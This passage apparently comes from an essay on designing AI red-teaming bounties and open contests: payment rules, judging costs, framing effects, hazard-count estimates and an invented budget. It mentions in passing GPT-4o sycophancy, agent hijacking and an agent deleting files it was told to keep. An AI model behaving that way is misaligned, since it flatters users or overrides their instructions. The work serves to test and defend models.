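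These provisions make the programme more open than a CBRN bounty but leave gaps. The 50% rule would exclude a hijacking attack that works one time in a hundred, even though such an attack could harm many people if attackers tried it on thousands of agents. Requiring a discrete fix discourages reports of harms that result from a model's general character. The programme covers OpenAI's products, so it wouldn't have caught the research agents that attacked Hugging Face.

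OpenAI's announcement gives no reward amounts, and the company doesn't appear to have published what participants have found. Its older security bounty shows that a standing programme can produce finds steadily. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the older programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, or about 12 a month.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

An experiment from 2011 suggests how to reward people for finding what a developer has overlooked. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost studied two classifiers that helped keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content.

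Such mistakes are hard to find by checking pages at random. Suppose one page in a thousand contains hate speech, and the classifier correctly labels 95% of those pages and 95% of the rest. A checker would have to read about 20,000 pages to find one piece of hate speech the classifier had missed, and would also come across about 1,000 false alarms. Checking the pages where the classifier's confidence is lowest turns up errors faster, but it can't reveal errors the classifier makes with full confidence, which Attenberg and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

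They therefore paid online workers to find pages that would fool the classifiers. Workers received about a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for each successful page, and trusted reviewers checked the answers. The scheme needed several revisions:

- Workers at first had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers showed them the classifier's verdict immediately.
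- Workers then sent mostly harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and simply insisted that the classifier was wrong. The researchers split the work into separate tasks for missed offensive pages and false alarms.
- Finally, they made the payment rise with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

In the final version, 27% of the pages submitted for hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% of a random sample spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with complete confidence, so roughly one submission in 15 revealed a serious blind spot.

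The errors also had patterns. A new model trained on some of the workers' pages classified the others fairly well, which would be unlikely if each page were unrelated to the rest. It did poorly on the errors from the random sample, so the two methods were finding different weaknesses.

The experiment is weaker evidence about unknown harms than its terminology suggests. Workers knew they were looking for hate speech or adult content, and reviewers could usually agree on whether a page contained it. Nobody knew where the classifier would fail, but participants in a universal-jailbreak bounty already look for unknown failures of that kind.

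The payment rule could still be useful for language models. If an output classifier gives an exchange a very low risk score but a panel later judges the exchange harmful, the developer could pay more than it would for a borderline case. This works only for subjects that the classifier covers.

For other subjects, the developer could write down before the contest what it believes about the model and how confident it is in each belief. For example, it might claim that the agent never deletes a file it was told to keep. Entrants would earn more for a counterexample to a claim the developer was 99% sure of than for a counterexample to one it already doubted. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a related method for classifiers, in which researchers approximate a model's confident predictions with readable rules and build challenges for workers around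 them. Such claims make judging easier, but they cover only behaviour the developer thought to describe, so the contest still needs an open category for everything else.

### What open-ended judging costs

Judges in an open contest can't check an entry against a list of what it should contain. Twitter found the grading rubric the hardest part of its contest, because it had to be concrete enough to rank entries but broad enough to allow for harms nobody had expected. The company awarded more points for some types of harm than for others, so it still had to decide in advance which types mattered most.

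General criteria avoid that problem but can reward the wrong entries. Suppose judges add up the five scores from the gpt-oss-20b challenge with equal weights, which the published rules don't specify. A minor flaw that scores 2 each for severity, breadth and novelty and 10 each for reproducibility and method gets 26 points. A catastrophic flaw that scores 10 for severity, 5 each for breadth and novelty and 1 each for reproducibility and method gets 22. The minor flaw is better documented and so easier to fix, but the developer would want to know about the catastrophic one first.

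The number of reports is another problem. The gpt-oss-20b challenge had more than 600 entries and seven judges. For every entry to get even one reader, each judge would have had to read at least 86 entries in the 16 days allowed. An entry could also contain five flaws, each with its own evidence. The organisers may have had help with a first screening, but the judges could hardly have repeated many of the experiments.

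Mistakes can get through under those conditions. Durner, who was among those invited to present at the closing workshop, later corrected a chart in his entry because an error in the baseline had reversed the direction of a result. His openness is admirable, and other entries may contain errors that nobody has caught.

Open contests are also poor at showing whether a model has improved. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker make 22,500 attacks on five models, varying only the instructions and the model under attack. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harmful behaviour and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions included explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% when they didn't.

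Those differences may partly reflect other features of the five instruction templates, and human participants might react differently. But Feffer and colleagues also found that changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, almost as much as changing the model (1.31). They conclude that results from exercises with different instructions aren't comparable. A developer that revises its list of topics each year can't tell whether a change in the number of finds is due to the model or the list.

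A lack of finds in an open contest is also weak evidence that no hazards remain, though duplicate reports can help slightly in estimating how many do. Suppose a developer splits participants at random into two groups that don't communicate. One group finds 12 hazards and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. If all hazards were equally easy to find, the first group would probably have found about 60% of them, since it found 6 of the second group's 10. That would put the total at about 20. The groups found 16 different hazards between them, so about four would remain. But both groups will tend to find the obvious hazards, so this estimate is too low. It also leaves out any hazard that nobody in either group would think of. Twitter noticed several reports of similar harms, so a developer should at least record duplicates before discarding them.

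### A combined procedure

Running both a fixed challenge and an open contest makes sense, because the open contest can't replace the fixed one's measurements. The fixed challenge should keep the same questions, pass mark and rules across model versions so that the developer can compare results. The open contest needs its own prize money and should cover products and long sessions that the fixed challenge leaves out.

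Before the round starts, the developer should write a dated list of the harms it knows about and mark which ones it has a test for. The panel can then sort each accepted report into one of three groups: harms with an existing test, known harms without one, and harms missing from the list. Without the list, people could easily decide afterwards that a find was obvious all along. The developer should pay well for reports of known harms without a test, because sycophancy in GPT-4o was one of these. Outsiders may also find them more often than new harms.

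The panel should include people from outside the developer who know different fields, such as medicine, fraud and child safety. Two members could score each serious report separately and write down their reasons before discussing it. They should judge severity first, then use the quality of the evidence to decide whether to investigate further, so that a vague report of a serious hazard gets investigated instead of getting a low score. To limit the workload, the bounty could ask participants for a short summary first, as in the Preparedness Challenge, and for a full report only if a first reader wants one.

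Participants also need to be able to report something outside the scope without being penalized. Twitter warned that it would close bias reports sent to its ordinary security bounty as not applicable. On some platforms, a rejected report can have lasting consequences. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, researchers gain or lose points depending on whether their reports are valid, and those whose score falls can gradually submit fewer reports. A sensible researcher will therefore keep quiet about an odd observation that may not qualify. OpenAI handles this better by passing reports between its safety and security bounties. A developer could go further by exempting good-faith reports from reputation penalties and stating in its non-disclosure agreement that participants may always use the reporting channel.

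The developer should then turn each accepted find into a test. If a participant discovers a dangerous route that the CBRN questions left out, the developer can write a new target question and rubric for it, and report those results separately at first. Harms without a malicious user need to be tested with a scenario instead of a forbidden question. For the file-deletion problem, the developer could vary the files, the numbers and the wording, and run the task several hundred times. Ten runs are too few, since one failure in ten is compatible with a true failure rate from under 1% to about 45%.

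### An invented budget

In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer has $240,000 for one round. The fixed challenge costs $40,000 to set up, plus $50 in prizes, model access and staff time for each hour participants work. The open category costs $20,000 to set up, plus an average of $500 per report. Reading and judging each report costs $200. The other $300 is the average cost of accepted finds, since one report in 50 leads to a find that costs $10,000 in prize money and $5,000 to turn into a test.

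The table shows three ways to divide the money. The chances of finding a jailbreak assume a constant rate, as in the earlier calculations.

| Fixed / open | Hours on the fixed challenge | Chance of finding a jailbreak that takes 1,000 hours on average | Chance if it takes 5,000 hours | Open reports | Expected accepted finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 / $0 | 4,000 | 98% | 55% | 0 | 0 |
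| $180,000 / $60,000 | 2,800 | 94% | 43% | 80 | 1.6 |
| $120,000 / $120,000 | 1,600 | 80% | 27% | 200 | 4 |

Moving the first $60,000 to the open category barely affects the search for a 1,000-hour jailbreak, and the developer can expect to find one or two hazards it would otherwise have missed. Moving another $60,000 affects that search much more. A developer in this position should probably spend about a quarter of its money on the open category. A developer that worries mainly about well-funded attackers might spend less, because moving the first $60,000 lowers the chance of finding a 5,000-hour jailbreak from 55% to 43%.

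The result depends heavily on how good the reports are. If only one in 200 leads to an accepted find, the average cost per report falls to $275, and the $60,000 pays for about 145 reports but only 0.7 expected finds. The developer also can't choose how many reports arrive. If it received 600, as in the gpt-oss-20b challenge, reading and judging them at $200 each would cost $120,000, twice the open budget, before paying any prizes. It would have to limit the number of reports per person or reject most of them after reading a short summary, and it might reject a strange but important report.
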